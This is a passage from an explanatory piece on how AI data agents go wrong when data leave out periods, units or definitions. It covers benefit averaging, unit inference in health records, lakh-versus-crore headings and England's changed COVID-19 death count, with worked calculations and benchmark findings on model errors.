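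The benefit rule bends twice. Its slope falls at an income of 100, where the benefit starts to shrink, and rises at 1,100, where the benefit is already zero. Averaging can therefore make the benefit too small or too large, as three people who claim all year and whose income alternates between two amounts show:

| Income in alternate fortnights | Correct benefits | Correct average | Benefit at average income |
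|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 1,100 | 100 and 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 600 and 1,400 | 250 and 0 | 125 | 50 |
| 0 and 200 | 500 and 450 | 475 | 500 |

The first person's income varies but stays within a range where the rule is a straight line, so averaging causes no error. The second would get a false debt, and the third would keep money they weren't entitled to. An agent therefore can't correct for averaging by adding a fixed margin in one direction. It needs data showing roughly how much the income varies and whether it crosses a point where the rule bends.

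### What the yearly total can still prove

An agent can still work out the smallest and largest debts that a yearly total allows. In the main example, the tax record shows 26,000 for the year. The person could have earned all of it outside the 13 fortnights of their claim and owe nothing. Or they could have earned at least 1,100 in each of those fortnights, which would mean they weren't entitled to any benefit and owe back all 6,500. The tax record is compatible with any debt in that range, including zero, so it can't show that the person owes anything.

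A smaller total narrows the range. If the person had earned only 5,200 that year, they could owe at most 2,350. This would happen if they had earned 1,100 in four of the fortnights when they claimed and 800 in a fifth:

4 × 500 + 0.5 × (800 − 100) = 2,350

Averaging would produce a debt of 650, which is possible but has no better support than zero.

Sometimes the total does prove a debt. If the person had claimed the full 500 in all 26 fortnights and reported no income, a tax record of 26,000 would mean that they owed at least 500, because even if the whole sum had arrived in a single fortnight, they would have lost that fortnight's benefit. The most they could owe is 11,800, and averaging gives 11,700. An agent with only the total would know that the person owes money but would need payslips to find out how much. An agent can safely act on coarse data when every answer within the range leads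 to the same action.

### Unemployment fraud in Michigan and pay dates in Britain

Michigan made a similar mistake with quarters and weeks. Employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim unemployment benefits by the week. In 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, MiDAS spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter and to have hidden that income while claiming.

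MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating such discrepancies as fraud, which requires intent. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings, it found that about 93% were wrong. Income spreading was only one cause. The system also issued fraud findings against people who did not answer a questionnaire in time, and many of them never saw it.

In Britain, the opposite problem arose with Universal Credit, a monthly benefit for people with low incomes. The system used actual payments rather than averages, but it assigned each payment to a monthly assessment period by the date it arrived. Suppose a parent earns £1,000 a month, paid on the last working day, and their assessment periods start on the last day of each month. In 2020, April's pay arrived on 30 April. Since 31 May was a Sunday, May's pay arrived on Friday 29 May. Both payments fell into the period from 30 April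 to 30 May, and the next period had none.

At the time, the benefit fell by 63% of earnings above a work allowance, which only some people received. With an allowance of £200, a round figure for illustration, the reductions over the two periods are:

one payment in each period = 2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 200) = £1,008

both payments in one period = 0.63 × (2,000 − 200) = £1,134

The parent loses £126, or 63% of the allowance that goes unused in the empty period, assuming that the benefit before reductions is at least £1,134. Four single mothers with this problem took the government to court. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the government's failure to make an exception for people in their position was irrational. The government changed the rules that November so that it could move one of the payments to another period.

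Averaging over the two months would have given the right answer here, because the parent earned the same amount each month. The exact payment dates were more detailed, but they showed when the money arrived rather than which month it was for. An agent therefore has to find out which period the rule is meant to measure, rather than always preferring the most detailed data.

### The same problem with areas

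Averages over areas hide detail just as averages over time do. An agent that sets a person's credit limit by the average income in their postcode commits the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using US census data from 1930. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. But among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was about +0.12, so foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The correlations differed in sign because foreign-born people tended to live in states where people born in the US were more literate.

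The results also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor grouped Iowa's 99 counties into larger areas in many ways. Depending on the grouping, the correlation between the share of elderly residents and the Republican vote ranged from almost −1 to almost +1. Weekly sales figures can similarly vary with the day the week starts, though usually far less.

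Area figures also limit the possible answers. If 70% of a district's adults rent their homes and 40% are unemployed, then between 10% and 40% both rent and are unemployed. An agent could use this range to plan how much rent support the district needs, but not to decide whether a particular tenant has a job.

### How AI systems mix up periods

AI systems make mistakes with time periods even when the dates are available. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataGovBench, a benchmark built from 178 public government datasets. Some of these have a separate table for each year, and the year appears only in the metadata, the description that accompanies the files. A model that doesn't check the metadata may query the wrong year's table, and the code will still run without an error because the tables have the same columns.

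Hasegawa and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that is now well behind the best. Choosing the wrong table accounted for 4.3% of them. The agent got about half of the benchmark's 414 individual questions wrong, so this is probably around nine answers, some of which may not have involved the wrong year. Some other categories also included mistakes with time. For example, "transformation errors" made up 23.2% of the wrong answers, and one of their several causes was misreading date formats, such as those that put the day before the month. Mistakes with periods were a small but real part of the agent's failures, even though the benchmark doesn't specifically test for them.

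An agent can't find a table's year by reading more rows if the year is not in the table. In a separate test without the agent's other tools, Hasegawa and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 200 rows per table instead of ten, and its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 27.5%. The test covered all kinds of questions, so it doesn't show how the extra rows affected errors with years.

Models that fetch figures from the web can also combine different periods in one calculation. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They list 22 types of error, including "temporal mismatch". Their example is a model that used a company's 2025 earnings per share with its 2024 share price.

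The price–earnings ratio is a share's price divided by its earnings per share, and investors often take a low ratio as a sign that the share is cheap. Suppose a share cost 20 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, when the company earned 2 per share. The correct ratio for 2025 is 30 ÷ 2 = 15, but dividing the 2024 price by the 2025 earnings gives 20 ÷ 2 = 10, which makes the share look a third cheaper than it is. In the more detailed of the study's prompts, this ratio determined 12% of a company's score.

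That prompt explicitly told the models to find the most recent data, but this evidently didn't guarantee that all the figures came from the same period. The models also reused old values from earlier answers, and sometimes acknowledged a mistake but kept the wrong number in the calculation. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because these would depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They report that the models improved considerably over the ten months but still made these general kinds of errors in January 2026.

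The study's simulated portfolios bet on the five highest-scoring companies and against the five lowest. With the detailed prompt alone, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 2.24% a month. When a person also reviewed the answers and had the models correct outdated figures, miscalculations and misread ratios, the margin was 3.04%. The results don't show how much of this difference came from fixing mismatched periods, and ten months of one country's shares is a small sample.

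Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend that models cite a source for every number, for instance with a document title or publication date. This would make many outdated figures easier to spot, but a figure's publication date doesn't show which period it covers. A company report published in February 2026 may contain the company's earnings for 2025, its debt on 31 December and its share price from the previous week. To compare these figures correctly, an agent has to record the period of each one separately.

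## Units and scales that are not stored with the value

A dataset can omit a number's unit as easily as its time period. A value of 150 in a column called "weight" could mean kilograms or pounds, and an agent can compute with it without knowing which. The unit may be in a manual or in a table heading many lines above the figure. If it isn't recorded anywhere, the agent has to infer it from the numbers, which works well for some units and badly for others.

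### What dimensional analysis can catch

Physicists and engineers check their formulas with dimensional analysis. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or time, and a unit is an agreed amount of it, such as a metre or a foot. Multiplying or dividing quantities creates new dimensions; for example, speed is length divided by time. Adding, subtracting or comparing quantities makes sense only if their dimensions are the same. A program that tracks dimensions will therefore return an error if it is given 70 kilograms to add to 2 metres.

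The same program would let an agent add 70 kilograms to 70 pounds, because both are masses. It would return 140, but the correct total is:

70 + 70 × 0.4536 ≈ 101.8 kilograms

To get this right, the program has to track units as well as dimensions and convert the pounds first. Software libraries can do this, but only if someone has attached the correct unit to each number. The bottle order would also pass a dimensional check, since 240 bottles a week and 80 cases a month are both counts divided by time.

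*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtle unit error in a database of crystal properties that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. One paper gave its values in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton, and the database stored the same numbers as picometres per volt. A coulomb per newton equals a metre per volt, but a picometre is 10⁻¹² metres, so the stored values were ten times too small.

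Two units for the same measurement can have different dimensions. American laboratories usually report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is mass per volume. Many other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which counts molecules per volume. A dimension check would stop an agent from comparing the two, but the agent couldn't convert them without knowing the substance. One mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL for glucose and 39 mg/dL for cholesterol. *Unit conversions between LOINC codes* identified 285 two-way conversions in LOINC, the most widely used system of codes for laboratory tests.

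A unit error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. According to the *Phase I Report* of NASA's investigation board, a ground software file gave the impulse from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226. Both units measure impulse, so a dimension check would not have caught the error. The project's specification required newton-seconds, but the numbers alone did not reveal that the file used a different unit. Engineers did fix formatting errors that had made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight.

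### Units declared far from the figure

Long financial reports often state the unit once, in a heading for a whole table. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) measured the distance between these headings and the figures they apply to in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), which differ by a factor of 100. The unit is given as lakh on 666 lines and as crore on 50. The heading that applies to a row of figures is a median of 13 lines above it, and at most 143.

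This distance matters because many AI systems split a long document into chunks in advance, search for the chunks most similar to the question and give the model only those. If the split falls between a heading and its figures, the model may receive 10,597.61 without the word "lakh". The correct amount, 10,597.61 lakh, is about 106 crore, but a model that has just seen other figures in crore might read the number as 10,597.61 crore.

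Tamang and colleagues counted the chunks that contained table figures but no unit. They then tried a splitter that looks up to 200 lines back for the heading and copies it into each chunk:

| Chunk size in characters | No unit, ordinary splitting | No unit, headings copied |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% |
| 1,500 | 36.3% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% |

The figures for ordinary splitting probably understate the problem. A chunk may start with the last rows of a table in lakh and continue with the heading of a table in crore. The chunk would count as having a unit, even though that unit is wrong for its first rows.

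Copying the headings nearly solved the problem with units at every chunk size except the smallest. It didn't solve the problem with periods, because at every size 27% to 30% of chunks still had no fiscal year. It also couldn't fix errors from converting the PDF to text, which had moved the decimal point into a different cell in a few rows. An interest rate of 11.00 became 1100, so an agent that copied the right line exactly would still get the wrong rate.

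Alternatively, an agent can search the whole document and read upwards from a figure to its heading. With such tools, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, answered 58.8% of 51 questions correctly, compared with 35.3% for the best version of similarity search. However, the chunks in that comparison already had their headings copied in, so the gap mostly reflects how hard it is to find one figure among thousands of similar ones and is weak evidence about missing units. A simple keyword search reached 51.0%, which is too close to the agent's score to show which method is better with so few questions. The study also covers only one document, and all three researchers are employed by or affiliated with the company that funded it.

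### How a wrong unit shifts a whole column

When no heading or manual gives the unit, the values may still reveal it. Reading a number in the wrong unit multiplies the true value x by a constant k, which adds a constant to its logarithm:

log(kx) = log x + log k

On a logarithmic scale, the values in a column with the wrong unit have the same distribution shape as the correct values but are shifted by log k, where k is the conversion factor between the units. For glucose in mg/dL and mmol/L, k is 18 and the shift is 1.26 in base-10 logarithms. For pounds and kilograms, k is 2.2 and the shift is 0.34.

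A single value is enough to identify the unit if the ranges of plausible values in the two units don't overlap. A range of L to U in one unit becomes kL to kU in the other, where k is the conversion factor, so the ranges don't overlap if k is larger than U ÷ L. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, 2026) accepts glucose values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, a ratio of 10, and the conversion factor for glucose is 18. The same range in mmol/L is about 2.2 to 22, so a reading of 5.5 must be in mmol/L and one of 99 must be in mg/dL.

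Adult weights might plausibly run from 40 to 200 kilograms, or 88 to 441 pounds, so a number between 88 and 200 could be in either unit. Researchers often accept an even wider range to avoid excluding real patients. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* kept weights from 24.9 to 453.6 kilograms. This filter would not catch an adult's weight recorded in pounds but labelled as kilograms unless the person weighed more than about 205 kilograms.

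That study also compared each person's measurements with one another, which can catch some of these errors. If someone has weights of 79, 80, 80, 81 and 176, the study's rules exclude the 176. The rules would not exclude any of the weights if all five had been recorded in pounds.

A whole column is much more informative than a single value. An 80-kilogram person weighs 176 pounds, and a few people do weigh 176 kilograms, but no ordinary clinic has patients whose median weight is 176 kilograms. Suppose the logarithms of correct values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and an agent assigns n values to whichever unit has the closer average. The probability of choosing the wrong unit is then:

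P(wrong) = Φ(−√n × log k ÷ 2s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With illustrative values for s, this gives:

| | Glucose | Adult weight |
|---|---|---|
| k | 18 | 2.2 |
| log k | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Assumed s | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Wrong with one value | About 1 in 70,000 | About 1 in 23 |
| Wrong with ten values | Practically never | About 1 in 35 million |

### When the test fails

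The calculation assumes that the whole column uses one unit. If a tenth of the weights are in pounds, the average logarithm rises by only 0.034, as if everyone were about 8% heavier. Patients at two clinics could easily differ that much. An agent could still separate a mixed glucose column value by value, because the readings in the two units don't overlap, but it would have to guess the unit for many of the weights.

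Inferring a column's unit by comparing its values with reference data also assumes that the people in both are similar. Ten-year-olds weigh about 32 kilograms, or 71 pounds, so weights recorded in pounds at a children's clinic would look much like weights recorded in kilograms at an adult clinic. More rows wouldn't help the agent tell them apart, and it would need another column, such as age.

Some conversions don't produce a constant shift. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so the agent has to try that conversion separately. Some conversion factors are too close to 1 to stand out, such as the 1.2 between British and American gallons.

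Errors can also combine. In the bottle order, the mistakes about case size and month partly cancelled, leaving the supply figure too small by a factor of 3. A column of such figures would be clearly shifted, but no single unit would explain the shift. The test will also flag the correct values if most of the reference data use the wrong unit.

### Missing units in health records

Health researchers have used this kind of inference on a very large scale. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, worked with the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pooled over 3.1 billion laboratory and other measurements from 55 US contributors. Units were missing from 41% of the contributors' records. For 52 variables relevant to COVID-19, the team:

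1. chose one standard unit for each variable
2. worked out a conversion formula for every other unit
3. had clinicians review each formula
4. converted the values
5. removed any result outside an accepted range.

Where a contributor had given no units for a particular test, the team compared its values with the pooled values from all contributors, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

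D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of values in each group that are no larger than x. D is close to 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. For the weights assumed above, D would be about 0.91 between a column in pounds and one in kilograms. The test compares entire distributions, so it can detect a difference in shape as well as a shift. But it treats a contributor's results as one group, so it can't separate values recorded in different units within that group.

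Bradwell and colleagues converted 88.1% of the values that had units, and inferred a unit for 78.2% of the records that lacked one. These percentages measure how much data became usable, not how many units were right. The last step would remove most glucose values with the wrong unit, but it would keep many weights with the wrong unit.

A unit stored with a value can also be wrong. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which combined data on kidney patients from several countries, lists "mmol" among the recorded units for creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Because mmol measures an amount rather than a concentration, a dimension check would catch the error. The same check would miss a mix-up between mg/L and g/L, which were also on the list, because both measure mass per volume.

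Naliyatthaliyazchayil developed a way to fix unit labels in 6.34 billion laboratory records of US cancer patients. A glucose result labeled g/dL, for example, probably either has the right unit or is missing an "m". If the unit is right, the software should multiply the value by 1,000 to get mg/dL. If the "m" is missing, the number is already correct. A value of 0.12 becomes a plausible 120 after conversion, while a value of 120 is plausible only without conversion. If both results are plausible, the software chooses the one closer to the median for that test. It also keeps the original value and a record of each change so users can reverse it.

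The share of records with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. "Correct" means that the record has the unit prescribed for that test. The software accepts a change if the new value falls within a range estimated from the same company's data, so a wrong conversion that produces a plausible value would count as a success. The study also compared the changed values with known correct ones, which would reveal a common error but not a rare one.

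People at the original source can often resolve problems that statistical methods can't. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, which describes a project at German university hospitals, concludes that only the local centres can code laboratory units adequately. N3C's *Data Life Cycle* reports that contributors improved their data after the project told them about quality problems. Documentation is less reliable. *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data* found that units were rarely present in British primary care records and that the data dictionaries were often unreliable.

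### Scale errors in data from scientific papers

For a material's properties, an agent may have several reports of the same quantity instead of a column of different patients. Manoj and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm y of each report and measure its distance from the median:

z = 0.6745 × (y − median) ÷ max(MAD, δ)

MAD is the median distance of the reports from their median, and δ is a minimum that keeps the test from flagging tiny differences when the reports are almost identical. The constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations. The method flags a value if z is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

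Suppose five papers report 10, 95, 98, 100 and 105. The median of the base-10 logarithms is 1.99, and the logarithm of 10 is 1. With δ at 0.03, as in the study's simulations, z is about −22 for the first report. The difference of −0.99 is close to −1, which suggests an error by a factor of 10. If a difference is within 0.12 of a nonzero whole number, the method generates a proposed correction that undoes the shift, here by changing 10 to 100. It also keeps the original number, because the correction may be wrong.

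Manoj and colleagues tested this on simulated data for 400 invented materials, in which 15% of the records were wrong. The errors included wrong scales, misread digits and values assigned to the wrong material. A simple limit on plausible values caught only 38% of the scale errors, while the study's full set of checks caught all of them. The method then repaired the values it had identified as shifted by a power of ten, and 92% of them ended up close to the true value. The other 8% had different errors that looked like such a shift.

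These scale errors were easy to find because they were all factors of 10 or 1,000, while correct reports of the same material differed by only about 10%. The repair rule requires a factor whose base-10 logarithm is close to a whole number, so it would not work for the glucose factor, whose logarithm is 1.26. An agent would have to add the factors that are likely in its data. The comparison also needs at least three reports of the same material, and over half of the simulated materials had only one.

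Physical laws can help check a single report, because they link different properties of the same material. In the crystal database, a calculation from two stored properties gave 103 picometres per volt for a third. The stored value was 10.73, almost ten times smaller, which revealed the unit error and suggested how to fix it. Business data sometimes have similar links. If an invoice lists a quantity, a unit price and a total, an agent can check whether the quantity times the unit price equals the total.

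The real data were harder than the simulation. GPT-4o, an older model, extracted the values, and software then rejected or held back about half of them. Manoj and colleagues compared 112 of the accepted values with a hand-compiled reference and found 30 defective, including nine with the wrong scale. Simple checks that didn't use the reference caught 21 of the 30. They missed two of the scale errors because the other properties needed for the comparison were incomplete or mislabelled. The 112 values came from three dense older papers, one of them a scan, so the error rate for typical modern papers is probably lower.

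Even a few scale errors can determine what an agent does if it acts on the highest or lowest values. In the simulation, 15% of all records were wrong, but errors made up 89% of the 20 largest values before cleaning and 1% after. An agent that used the uncleaned data to choose the most promising materials to test would have spent most of its budget on materials whose recorded values were wrong.

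## Columns with the same name and different definitions

Two columns can have the same level of detail, period and unit and still measure different things. For example, OpenAI has user tables that look similar but differ in whether they include logged-out users, so converting units can't make their totals comparable.

### How definitions differ

Definitions can differ in whom they count and in what they leave out. A company's profit may be before or after tax, and Sciore (1994) mentions figures that may or may not exclude a write-off for a pension plan.

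For rates, the denominator can also differ. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes two measures of youth unemployment. The unemployment rate divides the number of unemployed young people by those who have a job or are looking for one, and the unemployment ratio divides it by all young people. If 10 out of 100 young people are unemployed, 30 work, and 60 study and aren't looking for a job, the two measures are:

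rate = 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

ratio = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

An agent that used the rate for one country and the ratio for another would find a large gap between two identical job markets.

The US Census Bureau has two poverty rates. The official one considers only cash income before tax. The Supplemental Poverty Measure also counts tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, subtracts taxes and some necessary expenses, and uses different poverty thresholds. For children, the two rates moved very differently between 2021 and 2022:

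| Child poverty | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Official measure | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Supplemental measure | 5.2% | 12.4% |

The supplemental child poverty rate more than doubled from 2021 to 2022, largely because a temporary expansion of the child tax credit had ended. The official rate, which ignores tax credits, barely moved. An agent that compared the official rate for 2021 with the supplemental rate for 2022 would conclude that child poverty had fallen by about a fifth.

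A column's meaning may also depend on when its records were last updated. A file may list a person as a noncitizen because they were one at the last update, but an election official needs to know whether they are a citizen now. The Trump administration has urged US states to look for noncitizen voters with SAVE, a citizenship-checking system run by the Department of Homeland Security. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reports that some state officials found faulty data in it. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that an examination of the system found that 22% of the people it flagged were citizens. Records that predate a person's naturalization can cause such errors, but the 22% includes false flags from every cause. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*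 (2026) reports that the Court allowed the use of the system in September 2026.

### England's COVID-19 deaths

Statistics offices sometimes change a definition while keeping the column's name. Until August 2020, Public Health England counted the death of anyone who had ever tested positive for COVID-19, whatever the cause and however long after the test. UKHSA's explanation of the count, *Behind the headlines* (2020), says Public Health England chose this rule in April to avoid underestimating deaths. On 12 August it adopted a new headline figure, counting only deaths within 28 days of a first positive test.

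Lawless (2020), in *UK slashes official virus death toll by more than 5,000*, gives the effect on the total for the whole UK, and Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, give the effect on England's figures:

| | Old definition | Within 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK total | 46,706 | 41,329 | −12% |
| England total | 42,072 | 36,695 | −13% |
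| England, July only | 2,086 | 574 | −72% |

July's figure fell so sharply because the old count depended on how many people had ever tested positive, and that number could only grow. If 250,000 people had recovered and 1% of them died each year of any cause, the old count would have risen by about 200 deaths a month even if nobody had died from COVID-19.

An agent that combined a July file under the old definition with an August file under the new one would see deaths fall sharply, and might plan for far too few hospital beds. In July, the old definition also made England look worse relative to Scotland, which already used a 28-day limit.

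In the agency's review, the 28-day limit excluded 4,219 deaths, of which 2,295 (54%) had COVID-19 on the death certificate. The UK's nations therefore also adopted a second measure, which includes all deaths within 60 days of a positive test and later ones if the certificate mentions COVID-19. This measure reduced England's total by only 1,668. A separate count, based only on death certificates, included people who had never tested positive. The Jersey Evening Post reported a UK total of 56,800 for that count. The three UK totals, 41,329, 46,706 and 56,800, could all be correct under their own definitions.

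### Declaring what each column means

*Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, working paper 1997, journal article 1999) proposed a way for software to handle such differences. Madnick and Siegel, who had described the problem in earlier work, co-wrote it. Each source has a declared context, which is the set of conventions for reading its values. A program called a mediator compares the contexts and adds any necessary conversions to a query.

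In their example, a user wants to find companies whose revenue is higher than their expenses. One source lists revenue and another lists expenses. For the Japanese company NTT, the first has 1,000,000 and the second has 5,000,000, so a direct comparison leaves NTT out. Context interchange handles the query as follows:

1. The first source declares that it gives amounts in the currency of the country where the company is incorporated. Amounts in yen are in thousands, and all others are in single units. The second source declares that all its amounts are in single US dollars.
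2. A shared model identifies both columns as money amounts, which have a currency and a scale.
3. Each of these properties has a conversion function. To convert the scale, the software multiplies by the old scale and divides by the new one. To convert the currency, it looks up an exchange rate in another table.
4. The user writes the query as if the sources used the same conventions.
5. The mediator compares the contexts and rewrites the query in three parts. Revenue in dollars stays as it is, revenue in yen gets both conversions, and revenue in any other currency gets only the currency conversion.
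6. The database runs the rewritten query.

For NTT this gives:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600,000 dollars

This is more than 5,000,000, so the query now returns NTT.

Each source needs only one declaration, so 50 sources need 50 declarations instead of separate conversion rules for each of 1,225 possible pairs. The mediator can also answer questions about the conventions themselves, such as which companies' revenues have a different scale in the two contexts. It produces the rewritten query before reading any company data, so an agent could check the conversions or show them to a person before running the query.

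Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare include a real case. Two databases listed Daimler-Benz's sales as 56,268,168 and 97,737,000,000, which look about 1,700 times apart. The first figure was in thousands of dollars and the second in German marks, which were worth 0.58 dollars each at the end of 1993:

56,268,168 × 1,000 ≈ 56.3 billion dollars

97,737,000,000 × 0.58 ≈ 56.7 billion dollars

The remaining difference is below 1%, and rounding in the exchange rate is enough to explain it.

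### What a conversion cannot repair

A conversion works only if the available data determine the figure the agent needs. Firat's doctoral thesis at MIT extended context interchange to definitions that can be written as equations. For example, when one source gives profit before tax and another gives it after tax, software can add the tax back if some source lists it. Without the tax, no formula can recover the profit before tax, because two companies with the same profit after tax could have had different profits before tax.

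Public Health England could recalculate its death count because it had the dates of each person's test and death. An agent with only the old totals couldn't do this, and multiplying them by a fixed factor wouldn't work either. England's 28-day total was 87% of the old total, but applying that percentage to July's old count of 2,086 gives about 1,820 deaths instead of 574. The agent could conclude only that July's 28-day count was between 0 and 2,086, since everyone in the new count was also in the old one.

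The data needed for a repair vary widely:

| Difference | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Thousands of yen or single dollars | The exchange rate |
| Profit before or after tax | The tax paid |
| Youth unemployment rate or ratio | The number of young people in the labour force and in total |
| Deaths within 28 days or at any time after a test | Both dates for each person |
| Deaths after a positive test or by death certificate | The test result and certificate for each person |

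Sometimes nobody recorded the detail that distinguishes two values. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared tables in Wikipedia with Wikidata, a public database of facts. The elevation of Dakar was 22 metres in one and 10 metres in the other, possibly because the measurements came from different places in the city. An agent can't reconcile the two figures without knowing where each was measured. Wikidata could also mark a sprint result as coming from an Olympic semifinal but couldn't specify which semifinal, so a query for the fastest runner in the first one returned Usain Bolt instead of Justin Gatlin.

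### Matching columns automatically

Few sources declare their context as fully as Goh and colleagues' method requires, so software often has to guess which columns correspond. This task is called schema matching. A typical program compares the columns' names, values and any written descriptions, and combines the results into a score:

score = w₁ × name similarity + w₂ × value similarity + w₃ × description similarity

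The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The program then pairs the columns with the highest scores.

Suppose two tables have no descriptions, and the program gives names and values equal weight. The columns "cust_no" and "customer_id" might have a name similarity of 0.3 and a value similarity of 0.95, because they list mostly the same customers, so they would score about 0.63. England's two "deaths" columns have identical names. If the program uses the ratio of their totals, 0.87, as their value similarity, they score about 0.94. The program would therefore rate the death counts as a better match than the customer numbers, even though an agent should combine only the customer numbers.

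Comparing more values would not solve this, because definitions that overlap heavily tend to produce similar values. A high similarity score is good evidence that two columns concern the same topic, but an agent that adds or subtracts them needs to know that their definitions are the same. A written description can reveal the difference if it mentions the 28-day limit.

Language models can match columns better than simple spelling comparisons can because they can interpret common abbreviations and business terms. This ability can also lead to wrong matches when a column name has more than one usual meaning.

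### Multiplying revenue by a price

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examined 900 runs of three models on office tasks. One task was to find the total revenue from one product category in one region, which required three of the database's six tables. A column called ORDER_AMT already held the revenue from each order, but all three models sometimes multiplied it by BASE_PRICE, a column from a table they didn't need. DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, did this in 10 of its 30 runs and answered correctly in the other 20.

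Suppose a customer orders three items at a price of 50, so the order amount is 150:

correct revenue = 150

agent's revenue = 50 × 150 = 7,500

An order for 30 items at a price of 5 also brings in 150, but the agent would calculate 750. The error grows with the price, so an agent that used these figures to decide what to restock would favour expensive products even if they brought in no more revenue than cheaper ones.

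The multiplication would be correct if ORDER_AMT were the number of items ordered, which "amount" can mean. Roig instead suggests that models tend to use all the information they are given, relevant or not. Both explanations could be true. Looking at the values might have helped, since a dozen order amounts in a similar file from the benchmark ranged from 15,711 to 74,691, which would be strange item counts. A dimensional check would also have caught the error if someone had declared both columns to be in dollars, because multiplying them gives dollars squared.

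The models misread other definitions too. In tasks about orders above a value such as 24,734, Granite 4 Small and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes compared that number with the order's ID instead of its value. Maverick also sometimes counted the Southeast and Southwest as part of the "South", although they were separate regions in the data. DeepSeek sometimes took "inactive" orders to mean orders with any status other than "active". Several of these readings would be reasonable in ordinary English but were wrong for this data. All three models are now old and ran without extended reasoning, so current models may fail less often. TrustDABench, a benchmark for data agents, tests a more visible version of the problem, in which column headers conflict.

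### Six fields for each fact

An agent that collects figures from web pages can keep some of each figure's context with it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DataRecycle*, describe a system that stores six fields for every number it finds. From a sentence about Toyota and BMW's car sales in Europe in 2022, it extracts two facts:

| Entity | Attribute | Time | Scope | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
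| Toyota | Car sales | 2022 | Europe | 2 million | Cars |
| BMW | Car sales | 2022 | Europe | 1.5 million | Cars |

The fields help the system distinguish real conflicts from apparent ones. For example, two websites might list Tesla's annual sales in Germany as 200,000 and 250,000, but the figures don't conflict if the first is for 2022 and the second is for 2023.

If values still disagree, a language model rereads the original text to find out why. DataRecycle discards figures for the wrong entity or scope and extracts misread figures again. If the sources really contradict each other, it keeps both figures and shows them to the user. It asks the user what they meant if an attribute is ambiguous. "Solar capacity" can mean total installed capacity or the capacity added in one year. In one example, the system converts 116,800 megawatts to 116.8 gigawatts and groups it with the other figures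 for total capacity. It moves a figure of 32.5 gigawatts to a separate column because it covers only one year's additions.

This task resembles schema matching, except that each number comes with a sentence that may explain it. Recent models do well here. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the correct value 99.0% of the time and the correct unit 95.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was weaker at extraction, at 95.0% for values and 88.0% for units, but 98.2% accurate when auditing individual records. Even GPT-4o mini, a small and much older model, reached 91.0% in the audit. These results provide little evidence of how models would handle columns such as ORDER_AMT, which have no accompanying sentence.

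The six fields also don't guarantee that a definition is complete. England's two death counts for July would differ only in their values unless the attribute or scope included the 28-day limit. DataRecycle also merges compatible values, such as 3.5 and 3.54, before it looks for the causes of disagreements, so it could merge figures with different definitions if their values were close.

### One concept, several filters

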